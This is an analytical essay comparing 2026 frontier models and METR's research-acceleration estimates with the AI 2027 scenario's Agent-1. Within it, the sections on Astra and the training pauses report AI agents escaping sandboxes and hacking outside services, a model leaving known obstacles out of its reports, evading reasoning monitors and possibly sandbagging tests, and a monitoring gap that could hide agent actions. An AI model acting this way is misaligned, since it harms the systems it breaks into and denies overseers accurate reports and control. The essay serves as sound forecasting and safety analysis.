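There are two objections to matching Claude Mythos Preview with Agent-1. The more serious is that Mythos Preview is too good at hacking. This suggests that the skills AI 2027 grouped together in each model developed at different rates in reality, with hacking months ahead of research. Models improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result, as in hacking and mathematics. The other objection is that Anthropic hasn't said how much compute it used, so the two models can't be compared by scale, and the rumours about Mythos Preview's parameter count don't fill that gap.

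### The 80% horizon and the end of 2026

For the end of 2026, a central trajectory from the original timelines model predicts an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, according to the AI Futures Project. Three weeks of 40 hours make 120 hours, and Mythos Preview reached 3.1. The distance between them is a little over five doublings:

log₂(120 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 5.3

Anthropic's announcement came less than nine months before the end of the year, so horizons would have to double about every seven weeks to reach three work weeks by then. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, a model would reach that length around January 2028. A hand-drawn trajectory for the team's newer model is steeper still, reaching a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026.

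METR's curve also puts Mythos Preview short of the trajectory, which requires an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three weeks. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, the curve implies that the model would complete about 15% of those tasks. Even if the true 50% horizon were 55 hours, the top of METR's interval, it would complete only about 40%.

Mythos Preview was still close to the scenario's trajectory when it appeared, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The best models of late 2025 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, and the AI Futures Project found them almost exactly on this trajectory. Getting from one hour to 120 in a year takes about seven doublings. If these were evenly spaced, the trajectory would pass three and a half hours in early April. In the scenario each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the true value was somewhat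 lower. This is a rough reconstruction, and the uncertainty in METR's numbers is larger than the gap between Mythos Preview and the trajectory.

So Mythos Preview is weak evidence about whether the growth in time horizons is accelerating. Steady and accelerating trends predicted similar horizons for April, and their predictions diverge only in the second half of the year. Even then, it may not be possible to distinguish them using METR's current tasks, at least at the 50% level.

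### The gap between internal and public models

In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses better models than anyone outside can buy, which helps its research advance faster than its competitors'. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's gap between internal use and public release was often "at least a few months". Real companies had mostly released their models sooner. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's review guessed that customers got the best coding agents only about a month after the developers did. He pointed out that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 just 73 days after Opus 4.5, so the gap was shorter than that if Anthropic did not yet have Opus 4.6 when it launched Opus 4.5, though he admitted he was speculating.

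Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview on a known date, and Glasswing partners got it 42 days later. The public waited 105 days for Fable 5, but that was a different model, so its own gap between internal access and release may have been shorter. The gap in access to hacking capabilities has not closed. Glasswing now has three tiers of access, and security teams have to apply for the level they need.

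Lifland, speaking before METR had published its estimate for Mythos Preview, said that a closer race makes short gaps more likely. The AI Futures Project thought in February that the leading American company was at most two months ahead of the next. If a company with that lead keeps a model to itself for four months, a rival will probably start selling a better model than the company has on sale, and the company will lose customers who pay for its chips. OpenBrain has a lead of up to nine months, so it is under less pressure to release quickly.

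Anthropic waited anyway, which shows that a close race doesn't force companies to release every model immediately. Waiting may have hurt the company less than it seems, because it kept selling its Opus models and had a marketable version of the new technology by June. It also had a considerable internal advantage. For 15 weeks, its researchers had a tool that nobody else could buy for the same work, since Google and the other partners had agreed to use it only for cybersecurity. If the time horizon doubles every four months, 15 weeks covers most of one doubling.

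## GPT-6 Astra and the other releases of late 2026

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's best model in late 2026 is still Agent-1. A year of further training has improved it so much that by January the latest version could double the pace of algorithmic progress. The real companies released new models instead. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. All three released more models in November.

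Astra is much better at hacking than any version of Agent-1. Safety problems stopped parts of OpenAI's work for weeks at a time, which never happens to OpenBrain in 2025 or 2026. The stoppages make OpenAI's progress look slower than its technology alone would allow, but probably by only a few percent.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

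OpenAI's own risk ratings are hard to reconcile with Brockman's view that Astra might be AGI. The first model OpenAI released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the level of a good mid-career research engineer, was Astra's successor in November. By OpenAI's standard, then, Astra had not reached that level in AI research.

Astra was still a large step. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pre-training as well as reinforcement learning, which suggests a new base model. OpenAI claims that Astra leads in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and science. Outside results support the claim of a big improvement, at least on unfamiliar games and hard mathematics.

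OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to customers in Daybreak, a programme through which it also provides access for security work. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans came next, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI had given its own staff Astra only "weeks before launch", a shorter head start than Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview.

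A METR time horizon would do little to show how far Astra was ahead of earlier models, because Mythos Preview had already reached the limit of METR's tasks in the spring. A figure for Astra, Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 would probably be another lower bound.

### What the "Critical" level means

Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Critical in Astra's case means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

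After a High rating, OpenAI mostly had to add safeguards to the product it was selling. A model that may be Critical is also dangerous inside the company, so the framework requires safeguards during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to slow Astra's development until those safeguards were in place.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 7 August it announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capabilities. By the launch it had stated that Astra meets the Critical threshold, a stronger claim than it made in its precautionary ratings of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex.

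Astra was the first model to be rated Critical on OpenAI's own scale, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview might have met the definition of Critical five months before Astra did.

OpenAI restricted customers' use of Astra's hacking skills, giving advanced access to a group of testers first, with a wider group of defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse. OpenAI later limited a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

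The most telling evidence of hacking ability came in late September, when OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration errors in OpenAI's own systems, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. In the spring, an outside tester had found that Mythos Preview could not break out of a well-maintained sandbox. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's environments had configuration errors, but they were real systems that the company was trying hard to secure.

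In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team first worries about that sort of escape with Agent-2, in January 2027.

### From Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November. The table shows the main releases of the autumn and who could use them at launch. Most of the November details come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the developers' announcements.

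| Model | Date in 2026 | First users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Daybreak customers, then paying ChatGPT users |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | general customers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | a restricted group |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | general customers |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | verified organisations |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | general customers |
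| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | general customers, with extra limits on hacking |

Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's top model for only part of the autumn. Fable 5.2 beat it on almost every capability that Anthropic tested. On FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and Opus 5.5 scored 62.3%. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards and restricted access. On an internal test of rediscovering known software flaws, it found only 10.2% more than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had already been selling for seven weeks.

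Argon was the first of four Gemini 4 models, whose names replaced Google's "Pro" and "Flash" labels. Some lists date it to October, apparently because that is when more customers got access. Carbon followed in November and beat Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, 53.9% to 51.4%. That result is fairly credible because it comes from Anthropic's own comparison.

The November models scored close together on independent indexes. Fable 5.2 took first place from Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Fable 5.2 as "neck and neck" with GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's index.

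GPT-6.2 Astra matters most for the comparison with Agent-1 because of its High rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI tested whether the model could find out why the company's real research experiments had failed, write faster programs for OpenAI's chip, speed up the training of a small language model, and improve an existing model on a fixed budget. It made what thezvi calls a "huge jump" on the training-speed test. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released the same day, didn't reach High.

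All these tasks have a clear goal and a score. Mythos Preview did well on tasks of this kind in the spring but made elementary mistakes in daily work. thezvi thought the tests were good enough only when combined with experience from internal use. The rating covers only models OpenAI has released, so an unreleased model could have reached High earlier.

The system card describes some behaviour similar to that in AI 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles it knew about from reports on its work, much as Agent-1 hides evidence of failure. It was also better in some tests at evading software that monitors its written reasoning, and it more often showed signs of knowing it was being tested.

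That last trait makes other results harder to interpret. On biology, the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. thezvi suspects that the model held back, deliberately or not, because it recognised the tests. The evaluators also set different tasks, which could also explain the disagreement.

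### Two training pauses and a cancelled release

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined these jobs one by one before letting them resume.

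OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to sell. Separately, because Astra might be rated Critical, OpenAI now required its strictest security for all work involving the model. On 18 August, many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to safer systems.

The second pause began on 20 September and lasted 11 days. It followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The public learned of this only on 23 October. By then OpenAI had blocked internet access for the training runs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training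 after security overhaul* (2026).

In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. It told reporters that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at explaining to users what it had done. The decision was partly about safety and partly about product quality, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

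| What OpenAI stopped in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for sale | two weeks, by 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | still on hold on 18 August |
| Astra jobs that did not meet the new security standard | from 7 August, with many still waiting on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October |
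| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |

Training has therefore resumed, though some security questions remain open. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two evaluators have not verified the fixes.

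### Why OpenBrain never stops

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's security worries in 2026 are about spies and criminals stealing Agent-1's weights. Agent-1 lies about its failures only in a few rigged demonstrations, and real use no longer produces incidents as extreme as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The real OpenAI, by contrast, had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

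The prediction about incidents may be technically correct, because it covers models in real use and the July and September incidents happened in testing and research. But the scenario leaves out the kind of event that disrupted OpenAI most in 2026. The most likely reason is that models' hacking skills advanced faster than their research skills, as Mythos Preview had already shown. AI 2027 describes no trouble with containment until Agent-2, but real models could break out of a test environment before they were good researchers.

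The pauses were short and partial, and OpenAI kept releasing products. It lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, both during the second pause. This gives some support to the scenario's main point about competition. But OpenBrain doesn't stop its best model for even 11 days, and it has a much larger lead over its rivals than OpenAI had.

Slowing down for safety does become a serious option in AI 2027, but only in one of the story's two endings.

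### How much the pauses distort the comparison

The two training pauses of known length add up to 25 days. The Critical rating can't have delayed GPT-6 Astra by more than 27 days, the time between OpenAI's first announcement of the problem and the launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that nearly two months passed between the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The delay for customers was shorter, because OpenAI had planned to release the cancelled model in October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 17 to 47 days after the planned date, depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind, and it may be better than the cancelled model.

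A delay of this size barely changes an estimate of the pace of progress. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 19.5 months after AI 2027. Suppose that its abilities implied progress at 75% of the scenario's pace, and that the pauses had held it up by the full 25 days, or 0.8 months. Without them the pace would have been

0.75 × 19.5 ÷ (19.5 − 0.8) ≈ 0.78

The result is 0.81 with a delay of a month and a half, the longest consistent with GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation. Both corrections are small compared with the AI Futures Project's range of 70–90%.

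Even these figures probably overstate the effect on what the public could buy. Fable 5.2 went on sale eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI also continued smaller training runs and other research during the August pause.

During the September pause, however, OpenAI lost training time, and its researchers lost the help of its frontier models. If those models had given OpenAI Agent-1's multiplier of 1.5, it would have lost five and a half days of ordinary algorithmic progress over 11 days without them, or less if staff fell back on older models.

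OpenAI's new monitoring system also slows training, and will continue to do so after the pauses end. It uses extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the running of trained models) that it watches. With a fixed number of chips, the monitored work gets only 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%, of the computing it would otherwise have had. The system covers all reinforcement learning with tools, the kind of training that produced most of the recent gains, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can buy more chips to compensate, but a company in OpenBrain's position, with no such monitoring, could use those chips for a larger model.

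## How much the real models have sped up AI research

In AI 2027, AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic research by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, with Agent-1, and by a factor of 2 by January 2027. By October 2026, AI had probably sped up Anthropic's algorithmic research by a factor of at least 1.5, and the factor may have passed 2. It is much more doubtful that any real company had reached 1.5 by early 2026. The strongest evidence is METR's review of a single company, and the public cannot check most of the data behind it.

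### From AI-written code to faster progress

AI can write most of a company's code while barely speeding up its research. The share of code written by AI is easy to count, but it goes up when a model writes longer code for the same job, or when an engineer splits one change into three. Coding uplift is a better measure because it compares how long programming takes with and without AI. Even a large coding uplift has a limited effect on research, because coding is only part of the work.

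Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time coding and AI makes that part s times as fast. Then

speed-up of the researchers' work = 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ s)

If coding takes up 40% of research time, doubling its speed makes research 1.25 times as fast overall. Reaching 1.5 through coding alone would take a sixfold increase in coding speed, and even instant coding would give only 1.67, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. The 40% is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If coding took up 60% of the time, making it 2.25 times as fast would be enough to reach 1.5.

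If algorithms account for half of AI progress, as AI 2027 assumes, speeding up algorithmic research by 25% speeds up overall progress by only about 12%.

### Waiting for chips

Researchers who write code faster soon have more experiments ready than their company has chips to run. Economists often describe this kind of limit with a formula that multiplies the two inputs:

speed of algorithmic progress = (speed of research work)^0.5 × (computing power for experiments)^0.5

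The exponents are a guess that gives the inputs equal weight. If computing power grows no faster than it otherwise would, doubling the speed of research work makes algorithmic progress 1.41 times as fast, and reaching Agent-1's multiplier of 1.5 requires work to go 2.25 times as fast. In the example with 40% coding, doubling the speed of coding now gives a multiplier of only 1.12, and instant coding gives 1.29. Under these assumptions, faster coding alone could not give a company Agent-1's multiplier.

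When Anthropic's staff reported a median coding uplift of 2x, the AI Futures Project commented that limited computing power would keep the uplift for AI research as a whole much lower.

AI can partly get around the limit on computing power by making experiments less wasteful. It can catch a bug before a run starts, stop a hopeless run early, or make the training code faster. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview made a small training run 52 times faster. A company that could do the same for its real training runs would free up a great deal of computing power, but the test starts from code with a lot of room for improvement, while engineers have already spent years tuning the code used in real runs.

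### METR's trials with software developers

The best-designed measurements of how much AI speeds up coding come from outside the leading AI companies. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, and Dubach gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39% longer.

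The developers had expected AI to save them time, so the trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. It is a poor guide to the models of 2026, because it ended before GPT-5 came out and the developers knew their projects very well, which left the AI less to contribute.

METR (2026) began a larger follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. These correspond to speed-ups of about 1.22x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown.

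METR doesn't trust these figures as a measure of current uplift, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay and the difficulty of timing people who run several agents at once also made the figures less reliable.

Holding back tasks can hide most of an effect. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on the tasks developers submit and 50% on those they keep for themselves, and that they keep two tasks in five. If all the tasks are equally long, the trial measures a saving of 5%, while the true average is 23%:

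0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%

In an outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated an average speed-up of 6%, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. They made those predictions before they knew whether they could use AI. So developers have some idea of where AI helps, and the tasks they hold back from the experiment are probably the ones it helps with most.

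Staff at an AI company also have newer models than the public has, can use them almost without limit, and work with software built around those models, so the follow-up can't set an upper limit on how much AI speeds up their work.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic regularly asks its employees how much faster AI makes them, and their answers have risen very quickly.

| Best model at the time | Period | Reported speed-up |
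|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 1.25x, median of heavy users |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2x, median |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4x, geometric mean |
| Claude Mythos 5 | mid-2026 | about 6x |
| Unreleased model | October 2026 | about 12x |

The figures for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview come from the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the average of about 12x and says it was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5. The questions and samples changed over time, so the table shows the direction of the trend more reliably than its rate.

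METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The answers came from informal polls on the company's Slack, and respondents gave them little thought. METR also pointed out that a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Individual answers vary widely. A reader of the AI Futures Project's February review noted that reported gains with Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. Another Anthropic system card, which wunan discusses on LessWrong, gave a median of 2x for power users but a mean of more than 3x, so a few people must have given very high answers. wunan thinks such answers are too high, because the developers in METR's first trial also overestimated how much AI helped them.

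Employees may also count work they would never have done without AI. Someone who now produces five charts in the time one used to take may report a fivefold gain, even if the four extra charts hardly mattered. This problem probably gets worse as models improve, because more optional work becomes quick enough to do.

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on the company's own survey of model use. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could replace a researcher. AI 2027 describes this situation with Agent-1.

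Even if 12x were accurate, research would speed up by much less than 12 times. If it applied only to coding, and coding took 40% of researchers' time, their work would go 1.58 times as fast. If it applied to everything they do, the formula for limited chips would give a multiplier of about 3.5. A company could therefore get a very high number in a staff poll and still be well below Agent-2's multiplier of 3.

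### How much of the research Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so rating errors could affect these figures.

The index measures how much responsibility Claude has, which is different from how much time it saves. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time and that Claude finishes this part instantly. The researchers would then do everything in 74% of the time, a speed-up of

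1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35

Claude also helps with the other 74%, so the total effect could be larger. But Claude could lead a task without finishing it sooner than a person would, which would raise the index without speeding up research.

The trend is more striking than the current level. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes near full automation by the end of that year. This holds only if the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work was, but a company would normally hand over the easiest work first.

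OpenAI made a similar claim in September, when it said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The company's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028. The term "intern" describes what the system can do but doesn't establish how fast OpenAI's research is moving, so it can't be compared with 1.5 either.

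### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of research itself comes from METR's review at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw test results for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and internal surveys.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

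The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's best models gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimated acceleration depends heavily on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which did not include the newest of these data, gave an acceleration of only 1.7. thezvi concedes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. If the acceleration is real, outsiders who track only released models could miss most of it.

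METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that the models mostly assist people and rarely contribute something entirely on their own, which is also how Agent-1 helps OpenBrain in AI 2027.

### How fragile the estimate is

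The doubling depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's different methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate dropped to 1.4.

One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic improved unusually slowly before October 2025, which METR mentions as a possible source of error. A slow baseline would exaggerate the later acceleration. For example, if Anthropic's normal pace was 25% faster than the pace measured in that period, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to 1.5.

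The index also consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, on which models improve fastest, so METR warns that it may overstate Anthropic's progress. But METR says its estimate could instead be too low, because some growth rates may have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical impact grew.

It is harder to check whether AI caused the acceleration than whether the acceleration happened. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and describe some of the gaps. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and says that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

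Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and help other developers go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

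McCandlish's reasons are sensible, but a company preparing to go public also benefits if investors believe its research is accelerating. METR's independence makes the result much more credible than a claim by Anthropic alone, though it does not make up for the missing evidence on the 80%.

### METR's doubling and Agent-1's multiplier

METR's doubling is a measure of overall progress, while Agent-1's 1.5 applies to algorithms alone. To compare the two, one has to separate out the part that AI causes and then allow for the contribution of computing power. Let p be the overall pace relative to the earlier period. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration and algorithms account for half of normal progress, then

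implied multiplier = 1 + 0.8 × (p − 1) ÷ 0.5

| Overall pace | Where the figure comes from | Implied multiplier on algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | lowest of METR's methods | 1.16 |
| 1.3 | low end of METR's judgement | 1.48 |
| 1.4 | other companies' models included | 1.64 |
| 2 | METR's central judgement | 2.6 |
| 3 | high end of METR's judgement | 4.2 |

Matching Agent-1's spring multiplier requires an overall pace of only about 1.3 times the pace without AI, so Anthropic reaches it even if METR's judgement is far too high. At the central estimate, AI would be speeding up Anthropic's research more than the last version of Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's, and almost as much as Agent-2 does.

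The conversion is rough. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, an overall pace of 2 would imply a multiplier of 2. The multiplier would also be lower if algorithms normally contribute more than half of progress, because the same acceleration would be a smaller change relative to their usual contribution. But it would be higher if the baseline were researchers with no AI at all, since Anthropic's researchers already used AI in 2024 and 2025.

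The measurement also covers only one company in one month. We can infer little from it about February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, though METR believes AI's share of the acceleration has grown since late 2025. A measurement made in October is not enough evidence to call any model from February an Agent-1.

### Thresholds that Agent-1 would not cross

Some readers take Anthropic's system cards as evidence against such large effects. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. It considered the model about as good at AI research as Mythos 5 and not close to replacing Anthropic's scientists and engineers.

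In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR believed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on METR's assessment of a rough doubling and her own reading of Anthropic's policy.

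Agent-1 makes overall progress only 1.25 times as fast as normal, so a finding that AI has not produced a sustained doubling does not rule out a model like Agent-1.

As thezvi recalls it, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of "at least" 1.5x. This could refer to the pace of algorithmic research, which would match Agent-1 in early 2026, or to the overall pace of progress. An overall speed-up of 1.5x implies an algorithmic research multiplier of 1.8 if AI causes 80% of the acceleration and 2 if AI causes all of it, which would match Agent-1 at the end of the year. The overall pace is the more likely meaning, since the Haiku 5.5 card's figure of 1.7 comes from Anthropic's capabilities index.

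### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

In AI 2027, AI speeds up algorithmic research by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026. By its February review, the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the real speedup in early 2025 so much that its estimate for the end of 2025 only matched its original estimate for the start of the scenario. By this measure, real companies were roughly nine months behind the scenario.

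METR's first trial is the most likely reason for the change. AI 2027 came out three months before the trial's results, when there was little evidence except impressions and surveys. In the trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers down, which made it hard to believe that the tools of early 2025 had sped up research very much.

The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what the project had predicted. It argued that the better-known figure of 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and datacenter construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. The criticism is fair because the rest of the scenario depends on uplift. The project replied that revenue, another practical measure, had since overtaken the forecast.

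By August the AI Futures Project had made coding uplift its favourite way to forecast when AI will automate all coding. It assumes that the gain over human speed (the uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2x at the time, a doubling of the gain every five months, and full automation of coding at an uplift of 20x. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which puts automation in about May 2028:

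log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time comes partly from Anthropic's surveys. The reported speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain over 1x grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to around three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the growth was slower. The project argues that the surveys are still usable because a constant exaggeration would affect the level of the speedup much more than its doubling time, but this holds only if employees exaggerate no more now than they did a year ago.

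Kokotajlo used METR's second trial to put the lower bound for the current uplift at about 1.04x. The project also cites a private estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI made the work of AI researchers as a whole 1.7 times as fast. With limited chips, the earlier formula converts that to a multiplier of about 1.3 on algorithmic progress. So in August, well-informed outsiders' estimates placed the real companies a little below Agent-1.

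After METR's review, the AI Futures Project published an update on 10 November with "Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" in its title. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Kokotajlo and Lifland as writing that if METR is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of AI 2027.

If both of the project's assessments are right, real companies went from nine months behind the scenario to five months ahead of it in ten months, covering almost two years of the story. A sudden improvement in the models could explain some of this, especially since METR saw models that the public had not.

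But part of the change probably comes from the method. The February and August estimates start from how much faster individual people work, then lower that figure to account for other bottlenecks. METR starts from how fast the models improve, then estimates how much of the improvement AI caused. The two methods should agree but currently don't. Either AI removes more of the bottlenecks than the February and August estimates allow for, or something other than AI accounts for more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

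### Whether faster research makes itself faster

In AI 2027, better models speed up the research that produces still better models. This feedback accelerates progress only if AI's contribution grows faster than research gets harder. Suppose researchers without AI need a year to halve the cost of training a given model, and 18 months to halve it again. If AI doubles the speed of research (a multiplier of 2), the second halving takes nine months, so progress accelerates. With a multiplier of 1.2, it takes 15 months, so progress slows down even though AI is helping.

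METR originally thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing amounts of computing power. In its review, it found no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or chips for experiments would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

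People who forecast a fast takeoff discuss research taste more than any other bottleneck. In August, the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts at judging research ideas on tasks with checkable answers. By that measure, Opus 5 has better taste than Agent-2. But the comparison overstates Opus 5's taste, because much of research taste is choosing questions whose value nobody can check for months.

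Two members of the AI Futures Project see other obstacles. Lifland thinks a shortage of good training data could delay automation, particularly if developers can't rely fully on model-generated data. Brendan Halstead suggests trust could be the limit. If models' skills improve faster than their honesty and care, people will have to keep checking their work, and uplift will grow more slowly than technical skill.

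Despite these doubts, the team sharply shortened its forecasts in November. Lifland's median for an AI that can fully automate AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the authors now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Kokotajlo had thought there was only about a 4% chance of the acceleration that METR and others observed.

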